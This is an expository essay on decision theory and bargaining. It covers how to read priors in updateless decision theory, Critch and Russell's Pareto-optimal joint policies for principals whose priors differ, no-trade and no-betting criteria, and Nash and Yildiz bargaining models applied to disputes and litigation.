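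The method works if the woman has an actual belief and accepts the announced 50% as part of it. Tsakas explicitly assumes this. He notes that some theorists reject the assumption because they think a theory only has to predict choices, and he replies that people want to know beliefs for other reasons. For example, an investor asks a property expert about future prices so she can use the expert's belief in her own decision, not to find out whether the expert will buy a house.

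### Priors as degrees of caring

Dai's own account of probability goes further than saying that beliefs and values are hard to separate. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he considers four readings of the weights that an agent puts on possible worlds:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
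- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

Dai thinks the main problem with all four readings is arbitrariness. A prior should represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains information. For example, an agent could prefer worlds that a short computer program can generate, but which programs are short depends on the programming language, and a totally ignorant agent has no reason to prefer one language over another. Dai leans towards the fourth reading because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values, but he admits that this reading may just add another hard problem to the ones philosophers already have about values.

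One reader objected that on this view a creationist and a rational atheist would differ only in taste, and asked why people shouldn't care only about the worlds in which everything turns out well. Dai answered that caring more about a world doesn't change what happens in it, and that people already care about more than the pleasant worlds. He asked the reader to imagine a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. If the reader still wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets, Dai said, he already cares more about simple, orderly worlds. The reader conceded that this was a good point. Dai's reply shows that someone can hold this view and still act sensibly, but it doesn't show that someone who did buy the tickets would be making a mistake.

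Matolcsi (2026), in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, accepts that consequence and treats the choice of weights as a moral judgement. He assigns only about 0.1% of his caring to worlds on the basis of their mathematical simplicity and spreads the rest over others, such as the most dramatic or the best worlds. His behaviour still stays close to normal. He sees a world that seems to run on simple physical laws and has little idea how his actions could affect the dramatic worlds, so he estimates that the dramatic worlds should have only about 1% of the influence on his decisions. He admits that the numbers are more or less made up, but the example shows that agents with very different weights need not act very differently if their choices have little effect on the worlds they weight differently.

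### Whether some priors are more correct

Demski takes the opposite view in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. He observes that people who apply updateless decision theory to the counterfactual mugging assume that the coin really is fair, which makes the fifty-fifty prior the correct one. A thorough subjectivist can't say this, because on that view every coin simply lands one way or the other and the probabilities only describe someone's uncertainty. Demski counts a coin as fair if he can naturally see the toss as part of a sequence that settles near half heads and has no other pattern he can exploit. He calls such judgements "subjectively objective".

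Demski considers the main objection, which is that an agent has to trust its own prior because, by its own calculations, no other beliefs would lead it to better decisions. He replies that this holds only for alternative beliefs that the agent can write down in full. Alice can reasonably think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing exactly what they are. The reply shows that an agent can coherently look for a better prior than its own, but not that there is a single best one.

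Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, thinks that no prior is uniquely correct. In an exchange with Dai under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, she suggests that reasonable priors form a class in which the probabilities any two priors give to the same event differ by at most a constant factor. Agents with each prior are likely to do well in universes drawn from that prior. But agents whose priors belong to the same class can still disagree. A's and B's priors differ by at most a factor of 9, and A and B disagree about the $500 prize. Dai said that he would be unsatisfied if the choice of a prior turned out to be "subjective/arbitrary". He had also become doubtful about his earlier approach, and in the later discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* he said he was not sure that the prior is subjective at all.

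*Probabilities are not the right concept*, the first post in Matolcsi's series, presents the hardest case for pure subjectivism. If a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, it seems wrong to treat this like a preference for chocolate ice cream. You can usually answer the friend with evidence, because anyone with a sensible prior will have learned from all the rooms without Bigfoot in them. But evidence can't answer an updateless friend who knows that the room is empty and still pays for the sake of the worlds in which it wasn't, so if that friend is wrong, the mistake has to be in the prior.

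### What depends on the answer

A refuses and B pays whether their weights are beliefs or degrees of caring, as long as the two conditions hold. The distinction does affect whether either of them has a reason to reconsider. If some priors are more correct than others, B's weight of 0.9 on Y may be an error, and A's disagreement gives B a reason to check it. If the weights express caring, A and B are more like two donors who support different causes, and A's view gives B no reason to change.

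It also affects whether B's weekly payments benefit anyone else. If only one world is real and X is true in it, the $100 benefits only the predictor, and B can defend the policy only by saying that it looked best beforehand. If all possible worlds are real, agents in the Y worlds receive $500 because B's policy is to pay, and B can regard the payments as a transfer to them.

Demski imagines that people have found the correct human utility function and know how to build a working updateless AI, and only have to choose its prior. If the prior is too broad, the AI will sacrifice things people want for the sake of worlds they don't believe in. If it is too narrow, the AI will refuse trades between worlds that people would have endorsed. On the caring view, a utility function without the weights on worlds does not fully state what people value, so the builders would have to discover those weights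 too. Demski concludes that the AI should keep learning which prior is right, which requires it to be updateful about at least that question.

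## Joint policies that settle bets between priors

So far A and B have each chosen a policy alone. They can also adopt a joint policy, by signing a contract that covers every contingency or by building a machine that acts for both. They don't have to agree first about which hypothesis is true. Their disagreement often lets both expect more from the deal, because each is happy to accept terms that favour whoever turns out to be right.

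A *contingent contract* is an agreement whose terms depend on later observations. A joint policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no change to it would raise one party's expected utility without lowering another's, with each party's expected utility taken under its own prior. For now, we assume that the parties can bind themselves, so neither can back out later.

### Fixed weights under a common prior

The computer scientists Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, start from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If the parties have a common prior, a joint policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises the expected value of

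w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B

for some pair of weights that never change. The weights determine how much each party's utility counts, and the parties have to settle them by bargaining. Once they have done so, the joint policy acts like a single agent with one prior and one utility function.

The common prior lets the parties take one average instead of two. If both accept the expectation E, then w_A E(u_A) + w_B E(u_B) equals E(w_A u_A + w_B u_B). If A and B average with different probabilities, there is no single E to move outside the sum.

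### The cake

Critch and Russell use an example to show what goes wrong. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. These are the priors of A and B, with red in place of X and green in place of Y.

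| Joint policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it in half, whatever the colour | 20 | 20 |
| Red: all to Alice. Green: all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Red: all to Bob. Green: all to Alice | 3 | 3 |

The second policy is a bet on the colour. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from it, and Bob also expects 27, by the same calculation with the colours swapped. Both prefer it to the even split, although they know one of them will get no cake.

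No fixed weights can produce this bet. Suppose the robot sees the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus 1 − r times Bob's. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, an even split scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). So the robot gives the whole cake to Bob if r is below 1/3, splits it evenly if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it all to Alice if r is above 2/3, whatever its colour. At exactly 1/3 the robot is indifferent between an even split and giving Bob everything, and it might use the colour to break the tie, but Alice still can't expect more than 20. The same is true for Bob at 2/3. Every choice of r therefore leaves at least one of them expecting 20 or less, when both could have expected 27 from the bet.

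### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch and Russell's theorem replaces the fixed weights with weights that depend on the history. Each party starts with an initial weight. At a later history h, its weight is

w_j × P_j(h)

where P_j(h) is the probability that party j's prior gave to the observations so far, taking the robot's own past actions as given. At each history the joint policy then chooses the action a that maximises

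w_A × P_A(h) × E_A(u_A | h, a) + w_B × P_B(h) × E_B(u_B | h, a)

Each party's expectation uses their own prior, conditioned on h. The policy uses Alice's beliefs to evaluate what is good for Alice and Bob's beliefs to evaluate what is good for Bob, and gives more weight to whoever predicted the observations better.

With initial weights of one half, a red cake leaves Alice with a weight of 0.45 and Bob with 0.05. Giving Alice the cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, an even split scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. If the cake is green, the scores for Alice and Bob are swapped. If Alice had been only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the bet would have been worth 18 to each, less than the 20 from an even split, so the robot would have cut the cake in half. With these utilities, the bet beats the even split only when both are more than two-thirds sure.

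For a single updateless agent, the factor P(h) did not affect which action was best within a history. Here each party has a different factor for the same history, so the factors do affect the choice.

The ratio of the two weights is the initial ratio multiplied by P_A(h)/P_B(h), which is the quantity Z from the proof that opinions merge. The weights therefore stop shifting as the forecasts converge, but they don't return to their initial values.

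### The proof by mixture

The first of the proof's three steps is geometric. Any joint policy gives a point whose coordinates are A's expected utility by A's prior and B's by B's prior. The parties can also toss a weighted coin at the outset to choose between two policies, which gives every point on the line between them, so the attainable points form a convex set. Each point on the upper right edge of this set maximises w_A E_A(u_A) + w_B E_B(u_B) for some nonnegative weights, and the Pareto-optimal policies are the ones on that edge (if a weight is zero, ties need some care).

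The second step is to construct a single decision problem with the same score. A coin lands on side A with probability w_A and on side B with probability w_B, where the weights add up to one. If it lands on side A, the world behaves as A's prior describes and the payoff is A's utility, and likewise for B. Nobody sees how it lands. The expected payoff of any policy in this mixture is w_A E_A(u_A) + w_B E_B(u_B), so a joint policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is the best policy for a single agent facing the mixture.

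The third step uses ordinary conditioning. An agent in the mixture does best by maximising its expected payoff given each history h. By Bayes' rule, its probability that the coin landed on side A is proportional to w_A × P_A(h), and its probability for side B to w_B × P_B(h). Substituting these into the expected payoff gives the formula above.

So A and B's joint policy can be run by an updating agent with the peculiar belief that A's view of the facts and A's goals are either both right or both wrong. The agent therefore treats evidence for A's view of the facts as evidence for A's goals too. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), which presents an earlier version of the result, calls the coin a fiction and notes that mixing what is with what ought to be usually counts as an error. It also suggests that someone unknowingly following such a policy might feel that they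 were discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world.

The third step assumes that the environment responds only to actions, so it fails when a predictor responds to the policy itself. Suppose A and B jointly own an agent that splits all gains and losses evenly, and it meets the predictor who asks for $100 once X is known to be true and would have paid $500 under Y. Paying is worth −$20 to A and +$220 to B under their priors, so the weighted sum in the first step is higher for paying unless A's weight is more than 11 times B's. The history-by-history formula gives refusing the higher value at any weights, because each party loses $50 by paying once X is certain. For problems with cross-branch dependence, A and B have to compare whole policies, as in the first step.

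Critch was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI's announcement of his result, *New paper*, lists this separation between the machine and the world around it among the unsolved problems.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, using FrozenLake, a simple simulated world in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Their grid had two goals, and their agent served two parties, which the paper calls principals. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move fails with probability 0.2 and takes the agent to some other neighbouring square.

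The researchers computed a policy for the mixture of these two outlooks and ran it in both kinds of world. In the world where every move worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, in the top right corner. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards goal 1. Under principal 2's beliefs, eight successes in a row have a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so principal 1's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In the world with slippery ice, the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had assigned slipping zero probability, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

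The team also estimated the losing principal's expected reward from each position on the agent's path by averaging the rewards of 100 simulations in the world that principal believed in. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the ninth frame, then fell sharply. Principal 1 knew after one slip that the agent would never reach goal 1.

The experiment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) demonstrates the mathematics on one small grid, and there isn't much else to take from it. The objections in its NIPS reviews are mostly fair. One referee noted that the test problem had very few states and that the agent could observe all of them, although the theory covers agents that can't. Another doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

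### Sharing a sum under logarithmic utility

The robot with the cake gives everything to one side because each side values half a cake at 20 and the bet at 27. Parties who fear ending up with nothing would choose a less extreme bet. Suppose A and B must divide a fixed sum, the division can depend on the coin tosses, and each has logarithmic utility, so doubling its share is always worth the same amount. Critch and Russell don't work through this case, but the answer follows from their theorem.

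At history h, the policy chooses A's share s to maximise

w_A × P_A(h) × log s + w_B × P_B(h) × log(1 − s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives w_A P_A(h)/s = w_B P_B(h)/(1 − s), and therefore

s = w_A P_A(h) ÷ (w_A P_A(h) + w_B P_B(h))

Each party's share is proportional to its initial weight times the probability its prior gave to the evidence. With equal initial weights, A gets 74% after a single head, because A gave that head a probability of 0.74 and B gave it 0.26. The last column of the table shows what A would get if A had been certain of X and B certain of Y.

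| Lead of heads over tails | A's share, priors 0.9 and 0.1 | A's share, each certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 80% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 94.1% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 98.5% |
| 6 | 89.98% | 99.98% |

If X is true, A's share tends to 90%, and B's never falls below 10%, however many heads come up. This is because B's prior gave X some probability, so evidence for X can count against B's prior, relative to A's, by at most a factor of nine. If B had been certain of Y, each extra head would have divided the ratio of B's share to A's by four, and B's share would have tended to zero.

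If the tosses eventually reveal which hypothesis is true, A and B each expect in advance a log share of 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, which is the same as the log of a guaranteed 72%. A fixed split could give both of them at most 50%.

### Knowing each other's priors

Critch and Russell assume that the parties have common knowledge of each other's priors and have already accounted for their disagreement, so neither wants to revise its beliefs after hearing the other's. Otherwise, one party's offer to bet could give the other new information.

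In practice a party might lie about its prior. One of the NIPS referees thought the method discourages this, since a party gains by supplying a model that predicts well. That holds if the alternative is a worse model, but it does not protect against a party that hides how sure it is. Suppose the weights stay equal, B honestly reports 0.1 on X, and A, whose real prior is 0.9, claims 0.6. If X is true, A's share tends to 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, instead of 90%. If Y is true, A keeps 0.4/1.3, or about 31%, instead of 10%. By its real prior, A values this deal like a guaranteed 77%, up from 72%, and B's valuation falls to about 59%. Like a gambler, A gets better odds by seeming less confident. MIRI's list of open problems includes finding a procedure that rewards honest reports.

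### After the bet is lost

When the robot finds a red cake, an updating Bob no longer has a reason to like the contract. He expected 27 from it yesterday and now expects nothing, while an even split would give him 20. Desai and colleagues warn that parties in this position "may be tempted to end cooperation". Critch and Russell say the method could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties stay willing to uphold the contract once its bets are settled.

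Bob can't get out of the contract by offering Alice a better deal. The joint policy is still Pareto-optimal after the red cake appears, with Alice's weight now nine times Bob's, so any change that helps Bob takes cake from Alice. He has to break the contract or threaten to, so the parties need a court, or a machine that neither can alter, to enforce it. Without one, each can foresee that the other, if updating, would break the contract after losing, so they fall back on the even split and get 20 each.

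An updateless Bob evaluates his whole policy by his prior, which still gives red a probability of 0.1, but that alone doesn't make him keep his word. If Alice would have signed regardless of whether she predicted he would comply, his best policy is to sign, take the cake if it is green, and grab half if it is red. By his prior, this policy is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, more than the 27 he gets from honouring the bet. He complies only if her consent depended on predicting that he would.

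Suppose that Alice never mistakes an honest Bob for a cheat, and that she spots a cheating Bob with probability q, in which case she refuses the bet and they split the cake. Cheating is then worth

20 × q + 29 × (1 − q) = 29 − 9q

This is less than 27 when q is above 2/9, so an updateless Bob honours the bet if Alice has more than a 22% chance of seeing through him. An updateless agent pays Omega for the same kind of reason. Bob gives up cake in the branch where he loses because the policy of giving it up got him the bet in the branch where he expected to win. An updating Bob who has seen the red cake gets 0 by complying and 20 by cheating, so he cheats whatever the value of q.

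A and B's division of the sum works the same way over a longer period. After a thousand tosses that favour X, an updating B sees that the contract gives it 10% of everything from now on. If A agreed only because it predicted that B would comply, an updateless B still values the contract at the equivalent of 72%, as it did on the first day, and doesn't ask for new terms.

However, some parties gave the actual history no chance, like principal 1 after the agent slips on the ice. An updateless version of such a party would be indifferent between keeping the agreement and breaking it, because its prior puts no weight on anything that happens in that history.

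### Why a common prior rules out the bet

If Alice and Bob shared a prior, they couldn't both gain from betting. If they both assigned probability p to the cake being red, the bet would be worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob, for a total of 30, while the even split gives them a total of 40. For both to prefer the bet, p would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/3.

In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the no-trade theorem. If traders have a common prior and have already reached a Pareto-optimal allocation, private information that arrives later can't give them a reason to trade, as long as it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to accept the deal.

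A simple version follows from the averaging step in Aumann's proof. Suppose a deal only moves money from one trader to the other, and it is common knowledge that each expects to gain from it given their own private information. Each trader then expects a gain in every one of their cells inside M, the set used in that proof, so each trader's average gain over M is positive. But both averages use the same probabilities, and one trader's gain is the other's loss, so the averages must add up to zero and can't both be positive.

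Traders who share a prior should each treat the other's willingness to bet as a reason to doubt the bet. This reasoning doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, because their priors differ. Alice's willingness to bet on red tells Bob nothing new, since he already knows her prior and everything she has seen.

Financial markets are often used to test the common prior assumption. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) take the large volume of trade, and betting on horse races and elections, as a sign that people's beliefs differ.

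### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob both want the bet because they disagree. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that unanimity of this kind has no moral weight. The paper dates from 1997 and was influential long before a journal published it.

Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor country, L, and a rich neighbour, T. Some people in L want the bridge because they think it will bring a flood of goods and people from T, which will sweep away their backward way of life. The rest want it because they think L is too small to interest T's businesses, so the bridge will add a little convenience and leave their valuable traditions alone. He thinks an international organisation deciding whether to fund the bridge should give this unanimous support no weight.

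He argues that anyone who judges on behalf of a group needs reasons for the judgement, and that a preference alone is not a reason, since it might be a mere taste or the person might have overlooked something. The judge therefore has to look at the reasons behind the preferences, and in L these are opposed. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the agreement doesn't settle the question. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the starker example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

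In Mongin's formal version, two people have opposite beliefs about an event and opposite preferences between two outcomes. These differences cancel, so both people rank the same gamble first. The cake bet is an example. Alice thinks red is likelier and prefers that Alice gets the cake, while Bob thinks green is likelier and prefers that Bob gets it, so both favor giving it to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Mongin shows that in Savage's theory of rational choice, any two people with different probabilities and opposed preferences over some pair of outcomes will agree in this way on infinitely many gambles.

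Mongin's earlier work gives the worry formal support as well. It considers an impartial observer who has one set of probabilities and one utility function, and who always goes along with unanimous preferences. If the group's members differ in both beliefs and tastes, the observer has to copy the probabilities or the utilities of one member, and under a stronger version of the unanimity rule no such observer can exist. Critch and Russell's mixture avoids this result because it switches between A's goals and B's with the invented coin, so it doesn't have a single utility function in the required sense.

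Mongin considers respecting unanimity only when people agree about both probabilities and utilities, but he doesn't think this repair works, because even shared beliefs can mislead. For example, two people each privately draw a ball from an urn that holds mostly black balls and a few white ones. Both then report that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each must have drawn a white ball, since someone who drew a black one would think the total was probably zero, which is even. An observer can therefore work out that the total is two and both people are wrong. They would correct the mistake if they heard each other's reports, so the problem doesn't arise for A and B, who have pooled their evidence.

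Gilboa and colleagues offer a less drastic test, which compares two trades. In the first, Alice would give up two bananas for an apple, Bob would give up two apples for a banana, and they swap fruit. In the second, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they bet a dollar each. The same equations describe both trades, but Alice and Bob can't be wrong about which fruit they like, whereas Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil.

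The *no-betting* criterion counts one allocation as better than another only if everyone affected prefers it by their own beliefs and there is also some single belief under which they would all prefer it. It therefore allows some deals between people who disagree. For example, an inventor who is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed asks an investor, who puts the chance at 30%, for $1 million in return for half of a $10 million profit. At any shared probability above 1/6, the investor would still want the deal, so it doesn't depend on the disagreement and meets the criterion. The oil bet fails because no single belief would make both sides want it.

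The cake bet fails the criterion when the alternative is an even split, because no single p makes both agents prefer it. The 90–10 division between A and B fails too, because at any shared probability the two expected log shares add up to log 0.9 + log 0.1, which is less than the 2 × log 0.5 from an even division. The criterion is meant to exclude such gains from betting on a disagreement between priors.

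### Replies to the objection

Gilboa and colleagues name two views of probability that would make their analysis useless. The first is that probabilities are objective quantities that rational people can measure, so Ann and Bill should find the error and agree. Gilboa and colleagues reply that no such measurement exists for the chance of a war or next year's inflation. The second is that probabilities are only part of a mathematical description of someone's choices, and it makes no sense to ask whether they are mistaken.

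Dai's fourth reading of probability treats priors as degrees of caring, and it leads to the same conclusion as the second view. If A's prior measures how much A cares about what happens under X, then A and B's bet is like a trade of fruit. A gives up money in the worlds that matter less to A in return for money in the worlds that matter more, and neither agent has made a mistake. This reading therefore removes the objection completely. Gilboa and colleagues would not accept it for ordinary beliefs. Like Tsakas, they point out that people ask experts for their beliefs, for example about how warm Greenland will be in twenty years, in order to use them.

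Another reply is that the objection concerns outside observers rather than the people making the bet. Mongin asks what an observer should conclude from a unanimous preference, and he separates this from the principle that people may decide things for themselves. Alice and Bob aren't asking for an observer's approval. Alice thinks that Bob is the one who is mistaken and that the bet is good for her. I think this reply succeeds for two parties dividing their own cake, but it is much weaker when somebody must choose for them, such as a court interpreting the contract or an engineer deciding how a shared machine will treat its owners.

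Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the criterion might also be too narrow for agents who aren't Bayesian, that is, who don't reduce their uncertainty to a single probability distribution. This objection doesn't apply to A and B, who are Bayesian by construction.

Critch's own defence is practical. He worries that two nations that can't agree on a policy for a shared AI system might build separate ones and race each other, with less time for safety. A policy that settles bets looks better to both sides than a plain compromise, so it might persuade them to share. The no-betting criterion doesn't necessarily rule this out, because it compares the bet with what each side would get otherwise. If building separately is worth 12 to each side on the cake's scale, both would prefer the bet under any shared probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so it passes. If building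 separately is worth 22 to each, no shared probability makes both prefer the bet, so it fails. Both sides would still sign it, since each expects 27, but whatever the colour of the cake, one would end up with 30 and the other with nothing.

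## Bargaining when each side uses its own prior

Under Critch and Russell's theorem, A and B have many Pareto-optimal policies, because different initial weights lead to different policies. They have to bargain over the weights. Each agent's bargaining power depends on its *disagreement point*, which is what it expects to get if they reach no agreement.

### The Nash solution with two priors

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If they have different priors, each measures its gain under its own, so the agreement maximises

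(E_A(u_A) − d_A) × (E_B(u_B) − d_B)

where d_A is what A expects without an agreement, by A's prior, and d_B is what B expects by B's prior.

Suppose A and B have $100 to divide, care only about the expected amount, and get nothing if they can't agree. The best fixed split is $50 each, which makes the product of their expected amounts 2,500. If the split can depend on which hypothesis is true, A can take everything under X and B everything under Y. Each then expects $90 by its own prior, and the product is 8,100. Their expected amounts can't add up to more than $100 under a fixed split, but they add up to $180 under this bet, so different priors enlarge the set of possible agreements.

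The Nash solution also determines the initial weights. In *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2021) study experts who share a goal but have different priors. They prove that the experts' Nash agreement is one a single planner could choose using an average of their priors that weights each expert in inverse proportion to that expert's expected gain. The same rule gives the weights when the parties' goals differ, because a small increase in a party's expected utility raises the logarithm of the product of the gains by the increase divided by that party's gain.

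Suppose A and B divide a sum under logarithmic utility, as in the earlier example, but without an agreement A is guaranteed 25% of it and B 10%. A has less to gain from a deal, so its weight is about 1.6 times B's. A then gets about 94% of the sum if X is true and 15% if Y is true, compared with 90% and 10% under equal weights.

The solution doesn't depend on whether the priors are beliefs or degrees of caring. Rewriting A's prior as a difference in values doesn't change A's expected utility from any policy, so it doesn't change the product either. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) uses this kind of rewriting to extend its bargaining results from a common prior to different priors.

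### A dispute over a prize

Different priors can also make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting over it would reduce each side's payoff by 10. If each side gives itself a 0.5 chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Both would rather accept any division that gives each side between 40 and 60 than fight, and the Nash solution is 50 each.

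If each side gives itself a 0.8 chance of winning, each expects 70 from fighting. No fixed division of 100 can give both sides 70, so they fight. The same happens whenever both put their chances above 0.6. At 0.6, each expects exactly 50, and an even split is the only division both will accept.

Different priors can produce these numbers. Let X be the hypothesis that A has the stronger army and Y the hypothesis that B does. Suppose A assigns 0.9 to X and 0.1 to Y, B assigns the reverse, and the stronger army wins seven times in eight. Then A's probability of its own victory is 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, and by symmetry B's probability of its own victory is also 0.8.

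This problem also arises in lawsuits. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010) shows that risk-neutral litigants can't settle if the plaintiff's estimate of their own chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of it by more than the two sides' combined legal costs divided by the sum at stake. In the dispute over the prize, the estimates differ by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the costs are 20/100 = 0.2 of the sum at stake, so the condition is met. Yildiz cites Princeton University, which spent more than $40 million defending itself against the Robertson family before settling in 2008.

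Optimism doesn't fit the litigation data perfectly. Parties settle more often when an arbitrator has to choose one side's final offer than when the arbitrator can impose any outcome. Yildiz reports an argument by Farber and Bazerman that optimism alone can't explain this difference.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* calls a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. The war over the prize is costly in this sense, because it leaves the winner with 90 and the loser with −10, and both would have been better off if the loser had conceded 95 and kept 5. But the war is also a bet that each side expects to win, so by their own estimates, fighting is the best choice when the only alternative is a fixed division.

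### Optimism that lasts

Yildiz's *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003) shows that greater optimism about future bargaining power does not always make the parties take longer to agree.

In his model, two people bargain over a dollar that loses value over time. At each date, one of them, chosen at random, makes an offer, and the other accepts or refuses. Suppose the dollar is worth 60 cents on the second date and nothing after that. Whoever makes the offer on the second date can take the whole 60 cents, because the other person gets nothing by refusing. If each is certain of being selected, each expects 60 cents from waiting, so no split of the dollar on the first date satisfies both. They wait, although they know that waiting will cost them 40 cents in total.

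Now suppose there are four dates, at which the dollar is worth 100, 60, 36 and 21.6 cents, and each person is always certain that they will make every remaining offer.

- On the last date, the person who makes the offer takes all 21.6 cents.
- On the third date, each expects 21.6 cents from waiting. They would need 43.2 cents to agree and have only 36, so they wait.
- On the second date, each knows that refusing means waiting for the last date. The person making the offer gives the other 21.6 cents and keeps 38.4.
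- On the first date, each therefore expects only 38.4 cents from waiting. The total is 76.8 cents, which is less than the dollar, so they agree at once.

The longer horizon helps because each side will still be optimistic on the second date. A deal then would gain them little over waiting, so being the one to make the offer isn't worth much. Yildiz proves that if both sides know they will stay optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately. The theorem assumes that their beliefs are common knowledge and that seeing who makes the offers doesn't change their expectations about who will make later ones.

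But this doesn't help in the dispute over the prize. Yildiz notes that the parties may instead be optimistic about an option that either can take without the other's consent. In one of his examples, each party is certain that on the next date it will be able to walk away with an amount worth more than half a dollar today, even after discounting for the delay. They don't reach an agreement on the first date, however long the game is. Conflict, from which each side expects 70, is an option of this kind, since neither needs the other's consent to attack.

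Yildiz's theorem does not automatically apply to updateless agents. It requires steady optimism in the agents' forecasts, and an updateless agent's forecasts change with the evidence even though its prior never does.

### Whether an updateless opponent can be persuaded

In the dispute over the prize, arguing with an updateless opponent can be useful even though no evidence will move its prior. Suppose scouts send a series of reports, each of which names the stronger army with probability 0.8. These reports are like the earlier coin tosses, with a report that favours A counting as a head.

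| Lead of reports favouring A | A expects from fighting | B expects from fighting | Total | Divisions both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 140 | None |
| 1 | 75.5 | 54.4 | 129.9 | None |
| 2 | 77.0 | 29.5 | 106.5 | None |
| 3 | 77.4 | 11.7 | 89.1 | A gets 77.4 to 88.3 |
| 6 | 77.5 | 2.7 | 80.2 | A gets 77.5 to 97.3 |

Once the reports favouring A outnumber those favouring B by three, an updating B gives up on an even split and settles for at most 22.6. An updateless B does the same as long as A's offer after these reports doesn't depend on what B would have done after different reports.

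How much the reports move B also depends on how B interprets them, and the same is true of updating agents. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the dispute over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as one in which people interpreted the same evidence differently. Those who believed Iraq had the weapons presumably treated inspectors' contrary reports as biased.

B can also have good reason to ignore evidence that it believes. Suppose X now means that B's rival is strong, and the rival knows its own strength and can hold a military parade. A strong rival loses nothing by parading, while a weak one can fake a parade but loses 5 by doing so. If B's policy is to accept 20 after a parade and demand 80 otherwise, a weak rival will fake one, since it gets 80 − 5 = 75 with a parade and 20 without. B therefore always ends up with 20.

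If B's policy is to demand 80 whatever it sees, a weak rival has no reason to fake anything. It gives B the 80, because fighting would be worth only 2.5 to it. A strong rival fights, which is worth 2.5 to B. Under the two priors, ignoring parades is worth

with prior 0.1 on X: 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 80 = 72.25

with prior 0.9 on X: 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 80 = 10.25

Responding to parades is worth 20 under either prior. Ignoring them is worth more than that under B's prior and less under A's, so an updateless agent with B's prior ignores them and one with A's prior responds. The two policies are equally good at a prior of about 0.77.

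Once weak rivals know that B ignores parades, only strong rivals hold them, so a parade proves that X is true. An updating B that saw one would want to take the 20 instead of fighting for 2.5. But if B did that, weak rivals would start faking parades again. An updateless B keeps to its policy and fights a war it knows will probably go badly. It ignores parades only because its rival could profit by faking them, so it would still respond to the scouts, whose reports the rival can't influence.

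An agent may also want to seem harder to persuade than it is, to get better terms. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a party can bind itself before the talks, for example by committing never to accept less than half. If both sides try this, they are in a commitment race.

### Waiting for the other side to learn

Expecting new evidence can delay an agreement. Before any scouts report, A thinks it 90% likely that the reports will mostly favour A and persuade B, while B thinks it 90% likely that they will mostly favour B and persuade A. If neither loses much by waiting, both would rather wait.

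Yildiz analysed this in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), using the model in which chance selects who makes each offer, but now the parties learn from each selection. Suppose each party starts as confident as someone who has already watched ten selections and won eight, and so expects to make 80% of the offers. Suppose also that the prize loses 1% of its value at each date.

Yildiz proves that the parties always agree on a fixed date, and never earlier, whoever has made the offers until then. For these numbers, his formulas put that date between 10 and 13, by which time the delay has reduced the prize's value by 10% to 12%. Both sides can work out the date at the start, and both know that some immediate deal would leave each of them better off. They can't agree on which deal, because each expects the selections to favor it.

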